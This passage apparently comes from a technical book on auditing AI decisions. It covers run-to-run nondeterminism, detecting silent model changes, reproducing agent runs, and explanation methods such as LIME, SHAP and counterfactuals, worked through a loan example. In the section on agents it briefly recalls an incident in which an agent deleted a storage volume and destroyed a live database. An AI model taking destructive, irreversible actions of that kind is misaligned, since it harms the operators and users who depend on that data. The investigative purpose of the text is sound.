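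The effect is more dramatic in image generators. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, keeping the prompt and the seed fixed. Repeating a run under the same conditions always gave an identical image. But generating an image in a batch instead of alone changed nearly every one, and for two models that build images token by token, none of 100 matched. Only HiDream-O1 was unaffected, and only in two of the three number formats tested. Most of the new images were just as good, but one scoreboard that had the right digits when generated alone had wrong ones in a batch. In a smaller test of one model, the size of the batch affected the image but the other prompts in it did not. This is encouraging for investigators, who can in principle recreate the conditions of the original run if they know them.

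### The cost of repeatable answers

Making the order of addition independent of the batch slows a model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the new calculations. A later improvement cut the 55 seconds to 42. The slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests at once, where a single request for a repeatable answer cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 percent.

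Newer methods slow the system down less. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of the batches instead of rewriting all the calculations, and produces 15 to 324 percent more text than the batch-independent approach in the same time. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8 percent extra delay for its own system.

These methods don't work reliably on every model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a repeatable mode to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. A rival program, vLLM, also has one. Qin, Du and colleagues tested both modes in *Vosti* (2026) by comparing the models' raw scores digit for digit. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with one Llama model, but both programs failed some comparisons in every kind of test with a Gemma model. In one setup with Gemma, vLLM matched only 193 of 296 pairs when the batch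 changed. A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the text, but it means that a repeatable mode needs testing on the particular model. Qin and colleagues also built a system, backed by computer-checked proofs, that passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM.

To be able to reproduce a decision later, a lender has to use the slower, repeatable mode when it first makes the decision. If it used a fast mode on a busy server and switches to the repeatable mode afterwards, it will get the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the applicant received.

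### Whether it is still the same model

An investigator may also unknowingly be testing a different model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 online model services over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. All but three of these suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, two replied that they could not share details.

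An AI service can behave differently even if the model's parameters do not change. In August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs Anthropic's models made Claude Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours, as the programmer Simon Willison reports in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The version number stayed the same. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, another bug that month affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

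In 2026, the fault was in the software around the model. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why its programming tool, Claude Code, had become forgetful. A change in March was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because its staff were using different versions from the public. A log that records only the model's name would not reveal any of these faults.

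Outsiders can look for changes in an AI service by regularly sending it the same short requests and comparing the answers statistically. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops this approach. The comparison can show that something has changed since the last check, but it can't identify which model produced an answer before the checks began.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check past answers if the checker has a trusted copy of the model and the original seed. The checker feeds the provider's text into the copy and sees which token the copy would have picked at each position. Because the copy follows the provider's text instead of writing its own, one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. When the provider has run the right model, more than 98 percent of the tokens match. From 300 tokens of output, the method could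 almost perfectly detect a provider that had stored the parameters with less precision (4 bits each instead of 16). Smaller deviations, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, were harder to detect when the provider and the checker used different hardware.

For a loan decision, the single word "decline" would be almost no evidence of which model was running, but a written assessment of several hundred tokens might be enough to show that a very different model had been substituted. With a closed model, only the developer or someone it gives access to can make this comparison.

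### Agents and a changed world

Rerunning an agent also requires recreating the conditions it encountered. To repeat the PocketOS incident, an investigator would need the mismatched credential, the stray key and a storage volume for the agent to delete. The rerun would have to take place in an isolated copy of the system, because an agent that repeated its actions on the live system would destroy the database again.

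Agents vary from run to run even when their surroundings stay the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same command. Sampling was on, as it usually is in practice. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average and the details passed to them scored 0.69. Fewer than 5 percent of the final messages matched word for word. The choice of tools predicted whether the agent succeeded, while differences in the details mostly didn't matter. Details may matter more in riskier tasks, such as deleting a volume, where the volume's name is one of the details.

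Switching off sampling, by setting the temperature to zero, helps less than one might expect. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests models on grammar and translation, notes that answers then vary only on the few items where two options are almost equally likely. But agents write long texts and reach such near-ties early. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks by agents using three models. They ran each setup ten times, and the gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The scores varied at least as much with sampling off.

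In one task, two runs with sampling off were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first agent then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

Developers can control much of this in a test. *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock, fixed seeds and fixed model versions, and stores a digital fingerprint of each run to reveal any difference. Most of its 33 tasks then gave essentially the same result every time, and eight accounted for most of the remaining variation. For a past incident, an investigator can play back the recorded result of each command, but only until the agent issues a command it didn't issue the first time.

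### What to record

An exact rerun needs the inputs, model version, settings and action logs that an investigator would ask for anyway. Whoever operates the system should also save:

- a digital fingerprint of the parameter file, and the number format
- the seed
- the version of the software running the model, the type of chip and the size of the batch
- every token the model produced, with the probabilities of the main alternatives
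- for an agent, the result of every command.

The batch is the hardest of these to record because a busy server may regroup requests after every token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of chips can also significantly alter a model's answers. Most customers of an online service can't see any of this, so they depend on the provider to log it.

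### When an exact rerun is impossible

Without these records, the best option is to run the decision many times and report the spread. If the lender's model returns "decline" in 83 of 100 reruns, the investigator should report that figure with its margin of error, which puts the true rate between about 74 and 89 percent. Even if all 100 reruns returned "decline", the chance of an approval could still be as high as 3 percent. The report should also name the model version, because the reruns test the current system and the lender may have used an earlier version.

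A single rerun can be very misleading, especially with agents. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 34.4 percent of its tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. Variation between runs can also matter to the person affected. If the same loan application would succeed about one time in six, the lender can't attribute a refusal to the applicant's finances alone.

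An exact rerun establishes what happened and can provide what Creel calls run transparency, but repeating the trillions of operations behind a loan assessment and getting "decline" again does not explain the refusal. Bjarnason and colleagues could identify the token at which their two agents diverged, but not what the model had learned that made "search" and "check" almost equally likely there. To find out what made the difference, investigators have to change something and run the model again. If the original decision was a near-tie, even an irrelevant change, such as an extra comma, might reverse it, so a single reversal is weak evidence that the change mattered.

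## Explaining a decision from its inputs

An investigator who can rerun a model can test which inputs mattered by changing them, but even twenty inputs, each either changed or left alone, allow more than a million combinations. Researchers have therefore developed methods for choosing which changes to try and turning the results into a post-hoc explanation, a short account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards. The three best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation, can work just by running the model, so a lender can apply them to a model it rents from someone else.

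A loan refusal with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.60. The applicant owes 20,000 and has missed three payments. The lender compares her with a reference applicant, who owes 5,000 and has missed none, and runs the model on all four combinations:

| Debt | Missed payments | Estimated risk | Decision |
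|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.20 | Approve |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.50 | Approve |
| 5,000 | 3 | 0.30 | Approve |
| 20,000 | 3 | 0.80 | Refuse |

The debt alone adds 0.30 to the reference risk and the missed payments alone add 0.10, but together they add 0.60. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, so any method that gives each input a single number needs a rule for dividing that 0.20 between the two.

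### LIME: a simple model around one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that a complicated model often behaves fairly simply among inputs that are close to one another. The method has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of its features switched off. For a text this means deleting words, and for the loan it means using the reference value.
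2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to the results, and report its weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to explain. L is the sum of the squared differences between f and g over all the copies, each weighted by the copy's closeness π. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set π = e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

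If all four combinations in the loan example count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.15 and adds 0.40 for the debt and 0.20 for the missed payments. It puts the applicant's risk at 0.75 instead of 0.80 and is also off by 0.05 in the other three cases, because a sum like this cannot represent the effect of a combination. If each change to the applicant's file cuts a copy's weight to a tenth, the amounts added for the debt and the missed payments become about 0.48 and 0.28. The explanation therefore depends on σ, which the user chooses. The random choice of copies can also affect it, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to ignore such uncertainty.

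LIME needs fairly little computation. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, and one by an image network in about ten minutes. LIME can also expose a bad model. One of their classifiers distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy, but LIME showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

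### SHAP: dividing the credit

LIME describes what the model responds to near one case. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the difference between the applicant's risk and the reference risk among her inputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The method adds the inputs one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages that credit over every possible order.

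With two inputs there are only two orders:

- If the debt joins first, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.50, and the missed payments then raise it to 0.80. Each gets 0.30.
- If the missed payments join first, they raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.30, and the debt then raises it to 0.80. The missed payments get 0.10 and the debt gets 0.50.

The averages are 0.40 for the debt and 0.20 for the missed payments, which add up to the full difference of 0.60. For n inputs, the share of input i is

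φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S are added before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these shares meet three conditions: the shares and the starting value add up to the model's output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also showed that LIME gives the same shares if it weights the altered copies in one particular way.

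An exact calculation takes 2ⁿ runs of the model for n inputs, or 1,048,576 for 20 inputs, so the software usually estimates each input's share from a sample. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, tried this on a model that used people's Facebook likes to predict whether they were over 50. The model wrongly classified one 34-year-old user, who had liked 64 pages, as over 50. Five rounds of SHAP, each with 4,100 samples, produced five different lists of the three most important pages, and only Paul McCartney's page was on all of them. The lists agreed when the sample was eight times larger, but each round then took 21 seconds instead of 3.

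### Saliency maps for images

An image can have a million pixels, so switching them off in different combinations is slow. A saliency map instead shows, for each pixel, how steeply the score for a label such as "dog" would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The computer finds these slopes in one backward pass through the network, much as it finds the slopes for the parameters during training. This requires access to the model's internals. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such maps to highlight the parts of a picture that distinguish one class of object from another.

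A slope measures only the effect of a tiny change to a pixel. If the score for "dog" has levelled off, the slope may be close to zero even for pixels that show the dog. A method called Integrated Gradients instead averages each pixel's slope along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. In principle, the results for all the pixels add up to the difference between the blank image's score and the real image's score.

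### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, they look for an altered file x′ that minimises

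λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real file, y′ is the output the applicant needs, d measures how far apart the two files are, and λ sets how much it matters to reach y′. The search works like training in reverse, since the parameters stay fixed and the input changes. It starts from a random x′, adjusts it to reduce the total, and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Repeating this from several starting points can produce several counterfactuals.

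In the loan example, she would have been approved if either input had been at its reference level. The risk would have been 0.30 with a debt of 5,000, or 0.50 with no missed payments. Smaller changes would also have been enough. If the risk falls steadily as each input moves towards the reference, either a debt of 14,000 or one missed payment instead of three would have lowered it to 0.60.

How long the search takes depends on how it is done. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used a simple search that removes inputs one at a time and then in combinations, and it found explanations for the Facebook user in a tenth of a second. Removing just Paul McCartney's page, or just Elvis Presley's, would have changed the prediction enough that he would not have been shown the advertisement.

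### Two correct answers with different advice

An adviser who reads the Shapley shares would probably tell the applicant to deal with her debt first, since it accounts for twice as much of her extra risk, while one who reads the counterfactuals would tell her to fix whichever problem is easier. Both explanations are correct. The shares describe how the risk rose from 0.20 to 0.80, and the counterfactuals describe what would have kept it from passing 0.60.

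Changing the lender's threshold makes the difference clearer. At a threshold of 0.40, only curing the debt would have won approval, and at 0.25 she would have needed to cure both. The Shapley shares of the risk stay at 0.40 and 0.20 because their calculation doesn't use the threshold.

SHAP can explain the decision instead of the risk, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, but this doesn't solve the problem. At a threshold of 0.60, each input gets a share of 0.5, and changing either would win approval. At 0.25, the applicant has to change both, but the shares are still 0.5. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same thing when a simulated lender assessed real applications to Lending Club, an American loan website. For one refused applicant, the loan amount and her income got 0.5 each, and changing either would have won approval. When they lowered the acceptable risk by 2.5 percentage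 points, she needed to change both, but the shares stayed the same.

This makes counterfactuals the better choice for someone who wants to know how to get a loan. Shapley shares can be more useful to an engineer or regulator who wants to know what drives the model's estimates. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns that a counterfactual that names the easiest thing to change could hide that a decision depended mostly on something the person cannot change, such as race.

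### The choice of reference

The shares also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose the reference applicant wants the same kind of loan and also owes 20,000, but has missed no payments. The reference risk is then 0.50, so the missed payments account for the whole difference of 0.30 and the debt for none of it, even though the model, the applicant and the refusal are the same as before.

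*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables, such as loan files, rarely offer a neutral reference for comparison. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared four refused Lending Club applicants with the average, loan size was the most important reason for all four refusals. Low income became the main reason when they compared the same applicants with approved ones who had similar characteristics. One applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average, but only $123 more than similar borrowers.

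American lenders can also choose whom to compare an applicant with. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official guidance on the reasons lenders must give suggests either everyone who applied or those who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, and a lender could pick the one whose reasons it prefers to disclose. An applicant should therefore ask which comparison the lender used.

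Lundberg and Lee's proof doesn't settle which reference is right. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the calculation can be set up in many ways, which give very different results. Kumar and Chandran found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) that the choice of output also affects the result. In the loan example, the debt gets 67 percent of the credit for the risk, 50 percent for the decision, and 65 percent for the log odds, which many scoring models compute first. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the risk to one minus the risk.

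Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and they want anyone who publishes the shares to publish the assumptions too. A lender could easily do this, since one sentence is enough to state the reference and the output being explained.

### The meaning of a small change

Counterfactuals need a measure of distance, because a debt and a number of missed payments have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest

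d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies between people. Suppose it is 4,000 for debt and 1 for missed payments. Reducing the debt by 6,000 is then a change of 1.5, and having two fewer missed payments is a change of 2, so the lender would tell the applicant about her debt. At another lender, whose customers' debts vary by only 2,000, the same reduction counts as 3, and the explanation would mention her missed payments. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for her to find 6,000.

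A poor measure of distance can produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. When the measure treated a grade point and an exam point as equal, the answer was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, well above the usual maximum of about 4. The formula above instead gave a white student with the same grades and an exam score of 33.5.

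Both counterfactuals changed the student's race, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on it. But a counterfactual that keeps race the same doesn't show that race made no difference, because it describes only one way to change the result.

### Inputs that move together

Debt often rises with the number of credit cards a person has. Suppose the lender's model uses debt but not the number of cards. To calculate Shapley shares, the lender has to choose values for the inputs that have not been added yet. It can take them from other applicants without regard to the rest of the file, in which case the number of cards gets no share. Or it can use values that are likely given the inputs already added. Adding the fact that someone has six cards then raises the expected debt, so the number of cards gets a share even though the model doesn't use it.

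Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on Lending Club data and ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of share in turn. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their average values, one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. The estimated risk fell much faster when they ranked the inputs by the first kind. Similarly, if our applicant cancelled her cards because of the second kind of share, that alone would not affect her risk.

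The second kind is better for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second kind found more of the 40 than the first did. It can also help reveal that a model uses a permitted input as a stand-in for a forbidden one. A weakness of the first kind is that it may run the model on people who could not exist, such as someone who owes 20,000 on credit cards but has no card.

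Counterfactuals can also mislead when inputs affect each other. Wachter and colleagues treat inputs as independent, partly because it is difficult to work out how each one affects the others. They argue that this is reasonable for checking a file for errors, since a mistake in one entry need not affect the rest. It is less reasonable for advising an applicant on what to change. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who is told that a higher income would win approval, and takes a better-paid job. Changing jobs resets the length of time with the current employer, which the model also uses, so the lender may refuse again.

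### Changes the applicant can make

Our applicant cannot undo two missed payments, so the counterfactual about them gives her no immediate way to get a loan. She might have to wait until they drop off her record. The counterfactual is still worth knowing, because if two of the three missed payments were recorded by mistake, correcting the file would get her approved. She can act on the counterfactual about debt if she can find 6,000.

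Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user rate how hard each change would be, so that the search tries easy changes first and avoids impossible ones. They give the example of a man whom a system warns about his risk of a heart attack. He would learn little from hearing that a woman would not have received the warning, but he might find it useful to hear about several small changes to his habits. How hard a change is varies from person to person, and Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to estimate this properly. Few people would want a lender to know these things. The lender can partly avoid this problem by offering several counterfactuals and letting the applicant choose, although a long enough list would start to reveal the model.

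The lender may also have retrained its model and moved the approval boundary by the time she has paid off 6,000. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan. She may also make too small or too large a change, and with some models, not every step in the right direction improves her chances. For example, a model might score people who have been in their job for two to four years higher than those who have stayed for five.

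### Language models and thousands of tokens

If a lender gives a language model a 3,000-token application, the number of possible token combinations has 904 digits. Sampling reduces the work, but *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, notes that accurate Shapley shares can still take thousands of runs for a single case. Training a second network to predict the shares is much faster, but the explanation then depends on another network that may be wrong.

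A simpler remedy is to divide the file into larger pieces. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues for using whole sentences, because a token often has no clear meaning on its own. For a loan file, the natural pieces are facts such as the debt, the income and each missed payment.

Combinations matter even more in language than in the loan table. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review that says an actor "never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, but don't show that the two words do this only together. SPEX looks for groups of words that matter together. It can handle about 1,000 inputs because usually only a few groups have much effect.

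The search still takes a lot of computation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs in groups of up to five. At two seconds each, one after another, those runs would take about 11 hours. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs and reproduces the model's outputs roughly 15 to 25 percent better than scoring inputs one at a time. The largest language models in those tests had about 8 billion parameters, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

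When a model produces text, it is harder to decide what to explain, because the words it has already written are part of its input and can receive credit too. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a model's short answers to 120 questions. On average, 29 percent of the credit for a token went to the words the model had already written and 25 percent to the question. If the lender's model writes "the applicant's debts are high" and then "decline", the method may give most of the credit for "decline" to the earlier statement, and a careless reader would conclude that the debt figure in the file hardly mattered.

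Nguyen's solution is to state which question the scores answer. An investigator can keep the model's sentence fixed and divide the credit only among the facts in the file. This measures what the file contributed given that sentence, but leaves out the file's effect on the sentence itself. To include that effect, the investigator has to edit the file and let the model write everything again.

When a prompt is changed and run again, the new text may differ by chance. To account for this, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, run each version of a prompt many times and have a second program classify the results. When they asked the older model GPT-2 for "a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, the stories were negative on average. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, though many stories were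 still negative. The counterfactual therefore concerns how often something happens, and it depends on the threshold. If the aim had been to make very negative stories rare, removing that word might not have been enough.

In another test, the researchers gave two models news headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, and hid words until fewer than five articles in ten leaned right. Hiding one word was usually enough. But they ran each version of the prompt only ten times, and a headline that really produced right-leaning articles 60 percent of the time would fall below five in ten by chance about one time in six. Because the method tests every word, some of the words it picked out may have had little effect.

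Shapley shares have the same difficulty with chance. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes a trade-off between two ways of handling it. Saving the first answer to each version of the prompt makes the shares add up but hides how much the answers vary. Averaging over repeated runs gives steadier shares, but they may no longer add up exactly. *Shapley in Context* (2026) finds Shapley shares useful for explaining how language models read financial text, but lists the amount of computation as a notable limitation.

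For a lender, the most practical approach is probably to edit facts in the file and count how often the model declines it. Suppose the model declines the original file in 83 of 100 runs, but in only 40 of 100 when the debt is changed from 20,000 to 14,000. The debt clearly matters, and the lender can tell the applicant so in a sentence. The edit has to be consistent, because a file that gives the debt as 14,000 on the form and 20,000 on a bank statement might be declined for the contradiction. Hiding the figure has a similar drawback, since the omission can itself affect the decision.

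Testing 20 facts about an applicant one at a time, with 100 runs each, takes 2,000 runs. Testing every pair takes another 19,000. If the lender skipped the pairs, it would find no answer for an applicant who needed to change two things at once.

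## Checking whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation can be simple, sensible and wrong about the model. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of three missed payments, but its model relied mostly on her postcode. People in her area miss more payments than average, so neither she nor the lender's staff would find the explanation odd, and only a test on the model could reveal the mistake.

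Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that American law already requires it of lenders. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a testable definition, in which a faithful explanation predicts, within a stated margin, how the output will respond when someone changes the input. Researchers also test explanations by scrambling the model or planting a known cause.

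### Scrambling the model

Replacing a trained model's parameters with random numbers destroys everything it learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an image network. They made maps of a bird picture using Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They then randomised the network in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and after each stage compared the new maps with the originals.

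Maps of the plain slopes changed, as they should. But a method called Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers destroyed. With Integrated Gradients, the bird stayed visible through several stages because the method multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value, which leaves traces of the photograph in the map. However, the division of pixels into those for and against the label lost any relation to the original map almost immediately.

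The researchers also shuffled the labels on training images, including handwritten digits, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Someone who sees an outlined bird next to the label "bird" could easily mistake the outline for the network's reason for choosing that label.

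Later work made the test look less decisive. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that left the slopes unmodified responded to scrambling. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), even Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) pointed out that scrambling the layers near the output leaves some activity elsewhere nearly unchanged, so a good explanation may be right to stay similar. A noisy explanation can score well because the noise itself makes the versions from before and after scrambling differ.

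Researchers still use the test, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complement to other tests and acknowledges its shortcomings. A method that fails is suspect, but passing alone is little evidence that its explanations match the model, because a meaningless pattern that changed whenever the parameters changed would also pass.

### Removing the inputs it names

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the output. Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping only the named inputs and checking that the output stays about the same. Let s be the model's score in favour of refusal, x the whole application and R the inputs that the explanation names. The two standard measures are

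comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

These measures can favour opposite explanations. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit raise her score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent applications for credit add 2.5, so the total is 9.5. To remove a problem, the lender replaces it with an approved applicant's value. Here is how two possible explanations compare:

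| Reasons named | Drop after removing them | Drop after keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Missed payments, short history | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The explanation that mentions the short history scores better on the removal measure, because removing the history also cancels the effect of the credit use. It does worse than the other explanation on the measure that keeps only the named reasons, because a short history has no effect by itself.

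Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. A list of reasons alone doesn't specify whether they were necessary for the refusal, were enough to cause it, or contributed most to it, and each measure assumes a different answer. The right measure depends on what the explanation is for.

Their main case is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. It uses Shapley shares, which split the joint effect of 4 equally, so the history and the credit use get 2 each. A letter with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, she would have no reason from the letter to check it.

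The result also depends on what replaces the removed input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice can change which explanation method scores best. A network trained only on whole photographs may respond unpredictably to one with a grey square in it, so the drop in its score may reflect the damage to the picture. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues in which such damage could entirely account for an explanation's apparent faithfulness.

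*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore counts only the kinds of input changes that the model saw in training, such as hidden words if some of its training text had words hidden. A lender that rents a finished model can't train it on such changes, but it can replace an applicant's debt with a realistic amount instead of leaving it blank.

Researchers have started applying similar tests to explanations of what happens inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity in the network, and then altered the features to measure their actual effects. The size of the scores correlated with the size of the effects at only about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores predicted the direction of the effects no better than chance.

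### Planting a known cause

Usually nobody knows what a network relies on, so there is no correct explanation to compare with. Researchers can get around this by training a network to rely on something they chose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. For the hands, where the task was to estimate the patient's age group, the procedure was roughly this:

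1. Add a hospital tag to the training X-rays of children who have not reached puberty, and to no others.
2. Train a network on these images, so that it learns to use the tag as a shortcut.
3. Add the tag to X-rays of other patients, and confirm that the network now puts more than 85 percent of them in the youngest group.
4. Make saliency maps for this network and for a sound one that ignores the tag, and check whether only the first network's maps point to it.

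The researchers scored each map's similarity to a perfect map of the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and two unrelated images score close to 0. The four saliency methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the network that used the tag, so they detected it. But they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the sound network, so they often falsely indicated that it used the tag. When the planted cause was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods detected it reliably.

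The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Even among people who were warned, only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group used a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names, such as stripes.

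*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody anticipated. An engineer should still be cautious when explanations reveal no shortcut, especially if the shortcut could be as diffuse as blur.

### When methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods on the same decision and get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

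The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they took the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten had the same rank on both lists. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods based on slopes had almost no correlation (0.001). The methods tended to disagree at least as much on neural networks as on simpler models.

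In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the problem, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. These numbers are small, but choosing by intuition is worrying because it would favour the lender's false story about missed payments over the true one about the postcode.

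Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is false, since the methods may be measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same pieces, use the same reference and handle absent inputs the same way. The engineer should also increase the number of samples to see whether the difference goes away. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real conflict.

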